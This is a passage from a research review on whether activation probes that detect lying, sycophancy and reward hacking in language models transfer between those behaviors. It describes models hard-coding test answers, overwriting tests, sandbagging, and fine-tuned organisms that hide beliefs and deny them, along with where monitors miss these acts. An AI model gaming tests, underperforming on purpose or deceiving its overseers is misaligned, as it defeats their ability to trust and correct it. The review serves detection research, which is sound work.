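Reward hacking means exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored. It is a hard case for transfer because a model can do it without stating anything false. Suppose a model has to write a function that sorts lists, and it can see a test that checks whether [3, 1, 2] becomes [1, 2, 3]. It writes a function that returns [1, 2, 3] whatever the input. The function passes the test, and the model may even say in a comment that the answer is hard-coded.

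If a deception probe flags this response, it may have detected the cheating or a false justification, such as a closing sentence saying that the function works for any list. It may also be responding only to unusual code, since few honest functions return a constant.

The categories also overlap by definition. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) treats sycophancy as a form of reward hacking, because a model trained on human approval can earn reward by agreeing with people. Under that definition, a sycophancy probe that detects test tampering has transferred between two kinds of reward hacking.

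### A matrix for sycophancy, length and code

*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a full transfer matrix. It covers sycophancy, length bias (padding an answer because longer answers score better) and code gaming (hard-coding outputs or manipulating tests). A reward model, a separate network that predicts how much people would like a response, provides the scores. A language model called the Hacker learns to exploit the reward model's mistakes, while a classifier called the Auditor learns to tell those exploits from genuinely good responses.

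The Auditor is a neural network with three or four hidden layers and 25 to 50 million parameters, not a linear probe. It takes the reward model's activations as input, so its scores can't show how the model that wrote the response represents cheating.

| Trained on | Tested on sycophancy | Tested on length bias | Tested on code gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.58 |
| Length bias | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.55 |
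| Code gaming | 0.55 to 0.62 | 0.55 to 0.62 | 0.84 |

Beigi and colleagues give a range of 0.55 to 0.62 for the four transfer scores between code gaming and the other domains. The two scores for transfer to code gaming are 0.58 and 0.55, so at least one score for transfer from code gaming must be about 0.62.

Raw transfer scores between sycophancy and length bias differ by only 0.02 depending on direction. Normalization widens this gap because transfer to sycophancy is lower even though sycophancy is easier to detect. Normalized transfer is 0.92 from sycophancy to length bias and 0.74 in the other direction. If each score came from 500 genuine and 500 exploitative responses, the size of another detection test in the paper, this gap would be about 1.7 standard errors, so it may be due to chance.

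Transfer to code gaming is poor even after normalization, at 0.20 from sycophancy and 0.13 from length bias. Beigi and colleagues attribute this to code gaming forming its own cluster in the reward model's activations. But the other two domains are both prose, so the cluster may just reflect the difference between prose and code. A test on sycophancy about code, where a user insists on a wrong diagnosis of a bug, would help separate the two explanations.

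The classes also differ in who wrote them. The genuine responses are mostly the preferred answers from an existing dataset, while the Hacker wrote the exploits. An Auditor that relied partly on the Hacker's style could transfer between the two prose domains without detecting anything that sycophancy and padding have in common.

### When the behavior spreads but the detector doesn't

Beigi and colleagues also measured whether a model that learns to cheat in one domain starts to cheat in others. Training the Hacker only on code gaming raised its sycophancy rate from 36.2 to 58.7 percent, and training it only on sycophancy raised its code gaming rate from 4.2 to 28.3 percent. Cheating therefore spreads readily between these two domains, even though the detector transfers poorly between them.

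*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports a similar spread from reward hacking to deception. As OpenAI's o3-mini learned to reward hack, it became more deceptive about its use of tools, while a comparison model became less deceptive.

These results don't show whether a probe would transfer. Training might strengthen a general tendency to do whatever scores well, but that tendency could produce quite different activations in code and in conversation. A probe could also transfer between two behaviors because their datasets share a cue, even if training a model on one behavior never leads to the other.

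A third kind of transfer is the Auditor's effect on training. Beigi and colleagues multiplied each reward by a power of the Auditor's estimate that the response was genuine, so that suspected exploits received smaller rewards. An Auditor trained on length bias lowered code gaming from 61.3 to 51.6 percent, but its AUROC on code gaming was only 0.55, so better detection can't explain much of the drop. Cutting rewards almost indiscriminately may be enough to weaken the incentive to cheat. In a related test, code gaming was 56.9 percent under ordinary training and 39.6 percent with an Auditor trained on randomly chosen negative examples, which had an average AUROC of 0.58.

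### A deception probe applied to test overwriting

*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) applies a deception probe to a coding task in which Qwen3-4B can redefine the function that runs the tests. The probe is a small neural network that weights the tokens of a response and combines them into one score. It had an AUROC of 0.84, compared with 0.983 for a probe trained on the coding hacks. Its normalized transfer was 0.47.

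The researchers also set cut-offs on the deception data and applied them to the coding task:

| False positive rate intended | False positive rate on coding | Share of hacks caught |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.8% | 13% |
| 5% | 9.6% | 51% |
| 10% | 39.7% | 88% |

At the strictest cut-off, the probe missed seven hacks in eight. At the loosest, it flagged four honest responses in ten.

It is also unclear what the probe learned to detect. Its training data combined lies and deliberate underperformance with two sets of sycophancy examples, so the transfer may not come from the lies. Training a separate probe on each source would show which sources produce transfer.

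Wong and colleagues ran similar tests in two other settings. In a medical chat, the hack is to agree with a patient's wrong diagnosis, and a sycophancy probe trained on replies from deliberately sycophantic personas scored 0.65. In a biography task, the hack is to invent facts, and a hallucination probe scored 0.68. Probes trained on each task's own hacks scored 0.911 and 0.918, so normalized transfer was 0.29 and 0.34. The deception probe did better on test overwriting than the sycophancy probe did on sycophancy, so the name of a behavior is a poor guide to which datasets a probe will work on.

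All of these tests run in one direction. A probe trained on test overwriting and applied to lies would fill in the missing half.

### Shortcuts and lies as separate directions

*From Rebound to Remedy* (Wu and Tang, 2026) compared a deception direction with a shortcut direction on the same hacks. For each concept, Wu and Tang wrote 80 pairs of sentences unrelated to coding. In one shortcut pair, a worker rewarded for closing support tickets either closes them without fixing anything or fixes the underlying problem. In one deception pair, the speaker either hides their intentions or states them openly. Each direction is the difference between class means over 60 pairs, and it ranked the remaining 20 perfectly.

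They then trained two small models, Phi-4-mini-instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, on coding problems while allowing them to rewrite the tests. The hacking rate rose during training, and scores along the shortcut direction rose with it. The shortcut direction separated hacks from other responses with an AUROC of 0.97, while control directions for verbosity, formality and code style reached only 0.51 to 0.57. Scores along the deception direction rose only modestly, and the scores for hacks overlapped considerably with those for honest attempts.

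Wu and Tang suggest that the models represent hacking mainly as taking a shortcut, not as deceiving anyone, which fits the idea that a hack needs no false statement. But the shortcut sentences already describe reward hacking. The ticket example is about gaming a metric, and another is about satisfying an automated evaluator by including the right keywords. So the shortcut direction only had to carry over from prose to code, while the deception direction also had to carry over to a different behavior.

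The weak rise may also mean that the deception direction doesn't work on code. The 20 held-out pairs can't rule this out, because they were sentences like those used to build the direction. The direction could be tested on code with deliberately false comments. If it detected those, its weak response to hacking would be better evidence that hacking involves little deception.

Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, instead took directions from real coding hacks. They used 103 long transcripts of Qwen3.5-27B working on coding problems, some with tests that no honest solution can pass. The model usually decides to hack just before it acts, so a simple contrast between hacking passages and all other reasoning would also have captured whether the model was about to act. The researchers therefore built a second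 direction from passages where the model declines to hack, which also tend to come just before an action, and subtracted it from the first. Before the subtraction, the two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.35.

They used the result to steer the model. Let p = v·h be the projection of an activation h onto the hacking direction v, which has length 1. Whenever p exceeds a threshold τ, the method replaces h with

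h − (p − τ)v,

which brings the projection back down to τ. On the coding problems, this kind of steering cut hacking from 27 percent to 3 percent or less. The same directions also reduced hacking on 309 natural-language tasks, after the researchers had used 91 others to choose new thresholds.

So the direction's causal effect carries over from code to prose, but its ability to detect hacks may not. A direction can change behavior in a new setting even if its scores there don't separate hacks from honest answers, as the comparison of instructed and spontaneous lies showed. The need for new thresholds suggests that the projections had shifted.

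Meek and colleagues also steered the model while it wrote short stories in which someone asks the protagonist an awkward question. Steering toward hacking made the protagonist lie more often, and steering away from it reduced lying by a smaller amount. This suggests some link between hacking and lying. The top words decoded from the hacking direction also included "trick" and "disguise". However, telling the truth had a downside for the protagonist in every story, so lying was the easier option. A direction that represented only taking shortcuts could have had the same effect. Stories in which lying is harder than telling the truth would distinguish the two explanations.

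### Same data, different detectors

The form of the detector can matter as much as its training data. In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 173,561 attempts by Qwen3-8B at programming problems, using prompts that invited cheating. In some problems the model could edit the tests, and 98 percent of the cheating in that part of the test data was done this way. In others the tests were read-only, so the model could cheat only in the solution itself, for example by hard-coding the expected outputs.

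They trained several detectors on the same activations from layers 18 and 24. One, MultiMax, gives each token a linear score and averages the eight highest. Another, an attention head, learns how much weight to give each token. The AUROCs below measure how well a detector separates cheating from honest solutions to the same problem, averaged over problems, so a detector can't score well by recognizing problems where cheating is common.

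| Trained on | Tested on | Attention head | MultiMax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editable tests | Editable tests | 0.990 | 0.980 |
| Editable tests | Read-only tests | 0.671 | 0.959 |
| Both | Read-only tests | 0.997 | 0.997 |
| Both | New environment | 0.917 | 0.634 |

On familiar kinds of cheating, MultiMax and the attention head are almost equally good. MultiMax transfers much better from editable to read-only tests, but the attention head transfers much better to the new environment, where the model writes a single function and has no test file. Cross-validation on the training data had favored MultiMax, so it did not predict the attention head's advantage in the new environment.

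The new environment also has problems. Qwen3.5-4B wrote the solutions, but the detectors ran on a different model, Qwen3-8B, as it processed them. The cheating solutions came from versions of the writer that had learned to hack, and the honest ones from other versions, so a detector could score well by telling the versions apart. But both detectors were tested on the same examples, so the gap between 0.917 and 0.634 must come from the detectors.

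A second example is the detector in *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* (2026), which compresses the activations of all the tokens so far into a short vector and learns to predict both the next such vector and the label. Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained it on synthetic text before the model had learned to hack, and it later identified hacking tokens in the model's own responses with an AUROC of 0.995. It beat a linear probe and a difference of class means fitted to the same data. The test left out passages in which the model only considered hacking, which are probably the hardest to classify.

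Transfer also depends on the type of cheating. A MultiMax detector trained only on editable tests scored 0.951 on hard-coding, while one trained only on read-only tests scored 0.818 on test tampering. Test tampering also seems harder to detect, as a detector trained on every type scored 0.968 on it and 0.996 on hard-coding. Normalized by those scores, transfer is roughly 0.62 to hard-coding and 0.49 to test tampering, so difficulty explains only part of the asymmetry. The result may not hold for the attention head, which did much worse than MultiMax when trained on editable tests and evaluated on read-only ones.

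### Attempted and successful hacks

Even the definition of a hack can produce an asymmetry. *Countdown-Code* (2026) counts a solution as a hack only if it passes the visible tests, on the grounds that a failed solution hasn't exploited anything. Jiang and colleagues argue that a monitor should flag attempts as well, since a model that deletes one failing test and then fails another has still tried to cheat. They trained detectors under each definition on the same solutions with editable tests:

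| Trained on | Tested on | 88 linear probes combined | MultiMax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | Attempts | 0.962 | 0.981 |
| Attempts | Successes | 0.752 | 0.721 |
| Successes | Attempts | 0.303 | 0.650 |
| Successes | Successes | 0.987 | 0.968 |

Every row uses the same model, activations and solutions, so the linear probes' asymmetry of 0.45 comes only from changing the labels. The narrower definition counts failed attempts as negative examples, so training pushes their scores down. The scores for successes are less certain, because the test data contain only 333 successful hacks and 80 percent of them come from three problems. A similar pattern appeared in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where detectors trained on successes also did much worse at finding attempts.

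Jiang and colleagues tested the attention head on 2,132 solutions whose code contained no telltale words such as "hardcode" or "expected". It scored 0.980, close to its 0.989 on the full set of 3,463, so it doesn't rely on comments that reveal the hack. However, a simple classifier that used 22 features of the final files and no activations scored 0.985 on the main test data, compared with 0.987 for MultiMax. The detectors could therefore score this high by recognizing what hacked code looks like, without representing cheating more broadly.

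### The missing three-way matrix

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have trained probes for deception, sycophancy and reward hacking on one model and tested each probe on the other two behaviors. Mahadik and Skapars tested deception and sycophancy together but left out reward hacking. Bajwa and Poesio trained probes for deception and sycophancy, but tested each on new examples of the behavior it was trained to detect.

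Their deception results show why such a matrix would need several datasets for each behavior. On unfamiliar deception data, their five types of probe scored between 0.57 and 0.72, and at a false positive rate of 1 percent they caught between 2 and 8 percent of the deceptive responses. If a deception probe scored 0.60 on reward hacking, we would learn little about the difference between lying and hacking unless we also knew how it scored on unfamiliar deception data.

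Wong and colleagues produced versions of one model that overwrite tests, agree with patients' wrong diagnoses and invent facts, and they trained a probe on each kind of hack. Testing each probe on the other tasks, and adding a dataset of lies, would provide most of the scores needed to see how well probes transfer between these behaviors. All the probes would have to read the same version of the model at the same layer, since otherwise a low score might come from a change in the model.

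The test sets would also have to be fairly large. With 100 examples in each class, an AUROC of 0.80 has a standard error of about 0.03, so a gap of 0.05 between the two directions could easily be due to chance. With 500 in each class, the standard error falls to about 0.014. Because transfer depends on the form of the detector, the whole table should be filled in for at least two forms.

Finally, the coding examples would have to separate cheating from false claims and from odd-looking code. Four kinds of response would be enough, and each explanation predicts a different pattern of flags:

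| Response | Probe detects cheating | Probe detects false claims | Probe detects odd code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard-coded answer, openly admitted | Flag | No flag | Flag |
| Hard-coded answer, described as a general solution | Flag | Flag | Flag |
| Ordinary code, with a false claim to have tested it | No flag | Flag | No flag |
| Unusual but correct code, described accurately | No flag | No flag | Flag |

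## What does a score far below chance reveal?

A probe can score 0.5 because the feature it uses is missing from the test set, because that feature is present but unrelated to the label, or because two features cancel each other out. A score of 0.12 has fewer possible explanations. It corresponds to a separation of −1.66, as far from zero as the separation for a score of 0.88. Something the probe responds to must therefore differ a good deal between the honest and the misbehaving examples, but in the opposite direction from training.

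The test set's difficulty can't explain a score far below chance. Noise in the test set spreads out the probe's outputs and pulls the separation between the classes toward zero, but it can't reverse that separation, except slightly through sampling error. Flipping the probe's sign would turn a score of 0.12 into 0.88, but nobody would know to flip it without labeled examples from the test set.

### When inversion must go both ways

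The best probe for dataset A is w_A = Σ_A⁻¹δ_A. Whether it inverts on B depends only on the sign of w_A·δ_B, so the two directions of transfer depend on the signs of

δ_AᵀΣ_A⁻¹δ_B (from A to B) and δ_BᵀΣ_B⁻¹δ_A (from B to A).

If the covariances are equal, or differ only by a constant factor, these two quantities have the same sign, so an inversion in one direction implies an inversion in the other.

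To see how a one-way inversion can arise, take dataset A from the earlier example, where deceptive replies are higher by 2 on a deception feature and by 2 on a template feature. In a new dataset B, deceptive replies are again higher by 2 on the deception feature but lower by 4 on the template feature, so δ_B = (2, −4). All variances are 1, except that the template feature's variance in B may be larger:

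| | Template has variance 1 in B | Template has variance 9 in B |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC, A to B | 0.159 | 0.327 |
| AUROC, B to A | 0.264 | 0.859 |

In the first column, both probes invert, and normalized transfer is −0.316 in each direction. In the second column, the template varies so much within each class of B that B's probe gives it little weight and depends mostly on the deception feature. That feature has the same sign in both datasets, so B's probe transfers well. A's probe still relies on the template and still inverts.

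A one-way inversion therefore suggests that the two datasets have different covariances, unless one of the scores is close enough to 0.5 that noise could have put it on either side. Refitting both probes as difference-of-means probes can test this. Then w_A = δ_A and w_B = δ_B, so both signs are the sign of δ_A·δ_B whatever the covariances are. In the second column, refitting would change the 0.859 to 0.264. If the missing second inversion appears after refitting, the covariances explain why it was absent before.

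### When a true statement counts as the lie

The easiest inversion to explain is one that researchers built into the labels. Ying and colleagues paired true and false statements with a prompt asking the model to pretend to be a dishonest person making statements about the world. They labeled the true statements as lies because the user expects false ones after such a prompt. They call this expectation-inverted lying.

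Probes trained on these labels scored about 0.28 on the ordinary truth datasets. A score below chance is expected, since the probes learned to give true statements high scores, but it is surprising that the score wasn't lower. Probes trained on one ordinary type of truth can reach 0.99 on another, so a probe that had learned the same distinction with the labels reversed should score close to 0.

Disobedience is one candidate for the missing part. Every "lie" in the expectation-inverted set is a true statement that goes against what the user asked for. In most of the ordinary datasets, the user asks for a fact, so the false statements go against the request. A probe that detected only disobedience would score well above 0.5 on the ordinary datasets. On the expectation-inverted set, a probe that detected only truth would score near 0, and one that detected a mixture of the two could easily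 score 0.28.

The same mixture might explain transfer in the other direction. Ying and colleagues report a score of about 0.55 for probes tested on sycophantic and expectation-inverted lying. A probe that detected only falsehood would score near 0 on the expectation-inverted set. But a probe trained on the ordinary datasets need not separate falsehood from disobedience, and on the expectation-inverted set the two push its scores in opposite directions. These effects could cancel, leaving a score near chance even if the probe responds strongly to both.

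If the score for expectation-inverted lying alone is also above 0.5, this is a one-way inversion, and the two kinds of data must scatter differently. That would be plausible, since a dishonest character makes every statement in one of them. However, 0.55 is a rough figure for two test sets, so the score for expectation-inverted lying could be above or below 0.5.

Whether the probe has failed is also debatable. A lie is usually defined as a statement the speaker believes to be false, so a true statement by a character who was supposed to lie doesn't qualify. The inversion here shows that the labels in the two datasets are based on different definitions of a lie.

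### Role-play and sandbagging in small models

In the Apollo study, *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct wrote the role-play, insider trading and sandbagging responses. In August 2026, a researcher ran these responses through five smaller models of 1 to 9 billion parameters. For each model, the researcher trained a logistic-regression probe on each dataset and tested it on the other two, giving a complete three-by-three matrix. The probes used activations averaged over the whole response, from a layer at the same relative depth as Apollo's.

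Probes trained and tested on the same dataset averaged between 0.88 and 0.91, depending on the model. The 30 transfer scores averaged 0.468, but one pair of datasets had unusually low scores that pulled this average down. Probes trained on role-play and tested on sandbagging scored between 0.157 (Llama-3.1-8B) and 0.273 (Gemma-2-9B), while the other 25 scores averaged about 0.52.

These inversions are too large to be explained by which test examples were drawn, since the standard errors are at most 0.016. But the five results are not independent, because all five models processed the same responses with the same labels. A cue in the text would affect every model.

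The score for probes trained on sandbagging and tested on role-play would help show whether the two datasets differ in covariance. For Llama-3.1-8B, probes trained and tested on the same dataset score about 0.94 on role-play and at least 0.99 on sandbagging. If the two datasets had the same covariance, the formula would give a sandbagging-to-role-play score of roughly 0.25 to 0.35. A score above 0.5 would suggest that their covariances differ. Six of the other 25 scores are below 0.5, enough to include the sandbagging-to-role-play score for all five models, but the six could also be elsewhere in the matrix.

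A difference in covariance seems likely because the role-play responses are free-form dialogue, while the sandbagging responses contain reasoning, protocol tags and an answer to a multiple-choice question. The topic of the sandbagging questions also correlates with honesty. Most of the deceptive responses answer questions from WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge, and most of the honest ones answer general questions from MMLU. Ranking the sandbagging responses only by which test the question came from gives an AUROC of 0.946. A role-play probe that happened to give low scores to text about dangerous subjects would therefore score below chance on the sandbagging data, even if it detected nothing about honesty.

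Such cues are more of a worry because the 70B model wrote all the responses. A sandbagging label means that the 70B model withheld an answer it could have given. A model with 1 billion parameters may be unable to produce that answer, in which case its activations can't reflect withholding it. Yet a probe trained on the 1B model's activations for the sandbagging data separates the classes almost perfectly, presumably by using cues in the text.

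Probes might transfer better if each model had written its own lies. Researchers at Anthropic tested something similar by getting open models to lie in 12 settings and fine-tuning the same models to judge whether they had lied. The AUROC reached 0.95 on kinds of lie included in training but only about 0.70 to 0.75 on kinds left out. So using a model's own lies doesn't guarantee good transfer, though these averages show no sign of inversion. The comparison is loose because the detectors were entire fine-tuned models, not probes.

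A follow-up experiment on Llama-3.2-3B tested the format explanation more directly. It replaced each sandbagging response with a single sentence giving the same answer, and compared two ways of averaging the activations:

| Tokens averaged | Original responses | One-sentence template |
|---|---|---|
| Whole response | 0.221 | 0.428 |
| Last four tokens | 0.577 | 0.385 |

With the original responses, averaging only the last four tokens removed the inversion, although each way of averaging had its own probe, so the training activations changed too. The reasoning may be partly responsible for the inversion, since the whole-response average includes it, while Apollo left it out when scoring these responses. Removing only the protocol tags did not help in earlier trials. But the template raises one score and lowers the other, so no single explanation based on format fits the whole table.

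The inversion also depends on the rest of the procedure. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* trained role-play probes on Llama-3.1-8B, the model with the most extreme inversion, and they scored 0.606 on sandbagging. Probes trained directly on the sandbagging data scored 0.869, compared with at least 0.99 in the other study, so the probes in the two studies probably did not receive the same information. The score of 0.157 therefore does not show that this model represents role-play deception and sandbagging as opposites.

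### Lies about what the model knows

Researchers identified the cue behind one inversion. Liars' Bench contains 72,863 lies and honest replies from four open models. In its hardest dataset, a model reads a question about hazardous knowledge and must say whether it knows the answer. The reply is a lie if the model denies knowing an answer that it has given consistently elsewhere. The benchmark's probe for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, trained on instructed pairs and applied at layer 20, scores 0.12 on this dataset.

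The inversion occurs in more than one model and with more than one kind of classifier. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) tested five kinds of probe, including one that can use products of pairs of activations, at two depths in Mistral-Small-3.1-24B. All ten scores were between 0.12 and 0.19. Probes trained on part of the dataset itself scored 0.94 and 0.95, so the classes were easy to separate.

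Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Lies*, tried a direction that needs no labeled lies. They had Llama play deceptive characters, such as a spin doctor, and honest ones, such as a fact checker, and took the difference between the two groups' average activations. This persona direction also inverted, scoring 0.148 at layer 20.

Nothing in these scores points to a particular cue. A probe that responded to the length of a reply or the subject of the question could have produced the same numbers. The explanation came from counting what the replies contain. Of Llama's 139 lies, 125 are denials of knowledge, while only 135 of its 2,000 honest replies are. For a yes-or-no rule, AUROC is halfway between 1 and the value obtained by adding the share of lies flagged and subtracting the share of honest replies flagged. Flagging every denial therefore gives

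(1 + 125/139 − 135/2000) / 2 = 0.916,

without reading any activations. Flagging every reply that claims knowledge gives 0.084. The inverted scores of 0.12 and 0.148 are close to that, so a direction that merely gave denials lower scores than claims of knowledge could account for almost all of the inversion.

The persona direction might have acquired that sign because nearly all of its deceptive characters lie by controlling what they disclose, and none specializes in feigning ignorance. "I do not know" may therefore sound more like the honest characters. The inversion can also occur without deceptive characters, since a direction built from sycophantic characters and blunt ones scored 0.043 at layer 20. The cue is so strong that even random directions can reach 0.926 on this dataset at layer 40, so scores far from 0.5 are not remarkable in themselves.

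This dataset also gives an example of inversion going both ways. Suppose a probe can use only the persona direction and has to choose its sign from the training data. At layer 20, the direction scores 0.988 on insider trading. A probe trained on the false denials would flip its sign and so score 0.012 on insider trading.

Changing the layer can make the inversion disappear without solving the problem. Al Zami and colleagues trained a probe on instructed pairs, following the benchmark's recipe, and it scored 0.109 at layer 20 and 0.936 at layer 40. At the benchmark's cut-off, which flags 1 percent of ordinary chat, it caught none of the 139 lies at either layer. Without the count of denials, the layer 40 probe would look like a successful lie detector with a badly placed cut-off.

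### Holding the words fixed

Al Zami and colleagues first tried to repair the persona direction by adding ten characters. Four deny knowledge they have, such as an expert who pretends to be a novice, and six are honest about what they know. A direction built from these ten characters alone scored 0.919 at layer 40. But at the benchmark's cut-off, it flagged 88 percent of the lies, 95 percent of the honest denials and none of the honest claims of knowledge. It was detecting denials, and its sign happened to suit this dataset.

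To remove the cue, they kept only the replies that consist of exactly "I do not know the answer." That left 78 lies and 112 honest denials. The activations can still differ with the question, but the wording of the reply can no longer help. These are the scores at layer 40:

| Direction | All replies | Identical denials |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic and blunt characters | 0.167 | 0.686 |
| Original deceptive and honest characters | 0.593 | 0.715 |
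| Characters who deny or admit knowledge | 0.919 | 0.712 |
| Probe trained on instructed pairs | 0.936 | 0.779 |
| Knowledge direction | 0.865 | 0.793 |

The three directions built from characters score from 0.167 to 0.919 on the full dataset, but differ by less than 0.03 when the words are the same. That removes both the inversion and the apparent advantage of the new characters. The remaining signal may not reflect lying either, since random directions reach 0.733 on the same 190 replies.

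The last row shows an attempt to detect knowledge instead of deception. Al Zami and colleagues took 60 questions that the model can answer and 60 that nobody can answer, such as questions about unrecorded details of real places, and followed each with the same scripted denials. The knowledge direction is the difference between the average activations for the two groups. This direction also partly reflected the wording of replies. After they removed the part of it that separates denials from assertions, its score on all replies fell from 0.865 to 0.349, but its score on the identical denials barely changed, at 0.792.

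That makes 0.792 better evidence than the higher score on all replies. Still, the probe trained on instructed pairs does about as well as the knowledge direction on the identical denials, with a difference within the margin of error. The lies and the honest denials also answer different questions, so a direction could separate them by the questions' subject or difficulty.

The results also vary across models. On Mistral, the same test has 494 lies and 729 honest denials. The knowledge direction scored 0.840 and the original persona direction scored 0.784, both above the 0.755 that random directions reach, so wording doesn't account for everything the persona direction detects there. On Qwen2.5-72B, the knowledge direction did only slightly better than random directions, and no persona direction did better. On Gemma-3-27B, the knowledge direction did no better than random directions, but that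 test had only 34 lies.

A stricter test would use the same question as well as the same reply. A single model can't both know and not know an answer, so the test would need two versions of the model, one trained on the answer and one not, each denying that it knows.

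## Do the patterns hold when the misbehavior has been trained into the model?

Probes trained on prompted lies do worse on lies that researchers have trained into a model. Nobody knows whether probes transfer equally well in the other direction, because the main tests only cover transfer from prompted lies to trained-in ones.

Most of the comparisons so far kept the model fixed and changed the prompts. Testing a probe on a model organism changes the model too, because researchers have fine-tuned it to lie without being told to. A low score may then mean that fine-tuning has shifted the activations, so the probe's direction no longer measures the same feature. The model may also not hold the belief that would make its statement a lie. Or this kind of lie may lack the feature the probe uses, in any model.

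The simplest shift adds the same vector s to every activation. Each score changes from w·x to w·x + w·s, so the ranking and the AUROC stay the same, but the old cut-off is in the wrong place. A rotation does more damage because the probe measures a different mixture of features. Training a new probe on the model organism's activations fixes both problems, since an invertible linear map of the activations leaves the scores of a refitted Fisher's discriminant unchanged.

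Probes trained before fine-tuning often still work afterward. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reviews earlier work in which tools built on a base model usually worked on its chat version too, with some exceptions. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) describes a way to measure the shift in activations. The method fits a belief probe on the unmodified model, freezes it, and applies it to the activations of each fine-tuned version. If the frozen probe fails on a model organism but a refitted one works, the shift caused the failure.

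### Thirteen organisms and four detectors

In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute tested lie detectors on both kinds of lie. For prompted lies, they gave trivia questions to 31 open-weight models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, using 64 system prompts that encourage honesty and 64 that encourage lying. For each model, they kept only the questions it answered correctly under a neutral prompt.

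For trained-in lies, the researchers built 13 organisms from two 27-billion-parameter Qwen models. One organism assumes that the user is a woman and tailors its answers accordingly, but says it doesn't know the user's gender. Another makes deliberate mistakes on math questions asked in English, and a third invents academic citations about AI safety. To make each one, the researchers wrote a system prompt describing the hidden behavior, collected the original model's responses under that prompt, and had a second model edit them lightly. They then fine-tuned the original model on the edited responses with the system prompt removed.

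The organisms discuss the hidden behavior in their chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes before its reply), then deny it in the reply. The test questions cover both the hidden behavior and similar behavior that the organism doesn't have. For example, the gender organism is also asked whether it knows the user's age. It truthfully says it doesn't, so a probe can't succeed just by detecting denials.

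Cooney and colleagues compared four detectors:

- An Apollo-style probe, trained on instructed pairs.
- A "Did-You-Lie" probe, which asks the model after its reply whether it lied and reads the activations at the yes or no.
- A classifier that asks 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions after the reply and uses the log probabilities (logprobs) that the model assigns to "yes" and "no".
- A judge, GPT-5.5 Pro, which reads the transcript and the chain of thought.

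On prompted lies, all four detectors worked better on more capable models, with rank correlations between 0.41 and 0.71. On trained-in lies, the three that don't read the chain of thought did much worse:

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted | Balanced accuracy, trained-in | AUROC, prompted | AUROC, trained-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo-style probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
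| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The judge still had a balanced accuracy of 0.82. The comparison favors the judge because the researchers kept only responses whose chain of thought showed the hidden belief.

The Apollo-style and Did-You-Lie probes rank the lies equally well, both with an AUROC of 0.75, but the Apollo-style probe has a balanced accuracy of only 0.52, compared with 0.65 for the Did-You-Lie probe. The difference comes from the Did-You-Lie probe's better-placed cut-off. If scores for lies and honest answers follow bell curves of equal spread, the best possible balanced accuracy is Φ(d'/2), where d' is the distance between the two means in standard deviations. An AUROC of 0.75 then corresponds to a d' of 0.95 and a best balanced accuracy of about 0.68, which the Did-You-Lie probe comes close to.

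The original Apollo result also had a problem with its cut-off. Cooney and colleagues found that the released code set the cut-off using scores for individual tokens, when it should have used scores averaged over each response. Correcting this reduced the share of role-play lies caught at a 1 percent false positive rate from 96 to 73.2 percent.

An AUROC of about 0.75 on organisms also fits a result from a lie-detection competition. Al Zami and colleagues tested a probe trained on instructed pairs against eight of the competition's datasets, which came from organisms and prompted liars. It averaged 0.784 and ranked fifth among the 30 published entries.

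### Is the training to blame?

Shifted activations probably don't explain the drop, because Cooney and colleagues retrained the probes and the logprob classifier for each organism. To separate the effect of fine-tuning from that of the kind of lie, they also gave the gender organisms' system prompts to one of the original Qwen models, without fine-tuning it. The Apollo-style probe had an AUROC of only 0.68 on these prompted lies, and the unrelated-questions classifier scored between 0.65 and 0.70, so both detected this kind of lie poorly even without fine-tuning.

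The Did-You-Lie probe scored between 0.90 and 0.93 on the prompted version, so Cooney and colleagues attribute its later decline to the fine-tuning. But fine-tuning also let them remove the system prompt, which may have raised the probe's scores. The probe was trained on models ordered to lie and, in some cases, to keep lying when challenged. The gender prompt gives a similar order, telling the model to deny knowing the user's gender even if pressed. A probe that partly detected obedience to such an order would do well on the prompted version and worse on the organism, where the order is missing. A prompt that states the user's gender and gives a reason to hide it, without ordering the model to lie, would help test this explanation.

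The trained-in lies may also be harder for any probe to detect. Cooney and colleagues used the organisms' lies only for testing, so there is no diagonal score for them, and normalized transfer can't be calculated.

### Do the organisms hold the hidden belief?

A model fine-tuned to call the sky green is lying only if it still believes the sky is not green. It might instead have come to believe that the sky is green, or learned to produce the sentence without representing it as false.

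Smith and colleagues argue that this makes strategic deception very hard to label. They borrow a distinction from research on animals. An opossum that plays dead is reacting to a threat, while a poker player bluffs to influence what the opponent believes. A model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice looks more like the opossum. Telling a reaction from a strategy requires further experiments, such as checking whether the behavior changes when the listener is plainly skeptical.

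Smith and colleagues no longer think that fine-tuning solves the problem, though they had hoped it would give a model a known belief to lie about. Ordinary fine-tuning trains a model's behavior, so researchers still have to find out what the model believes. If it has also learned to hide the belief, asking it won't help. They suggest using beliefs that affect the model's other behavior, such as its belief about the user's gender.

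Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of open-weight model organisms and found that none had strong enough evidence of the hidden belief. For three families, including the organisms in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, the developers had checked only the behavior. The developers of the sandbagging models said that these "probably don't conceptualise themselves as sandbagging." This makes the labels in many earlier tests uncertain, though it doesn't prove that the beliefs are absent.

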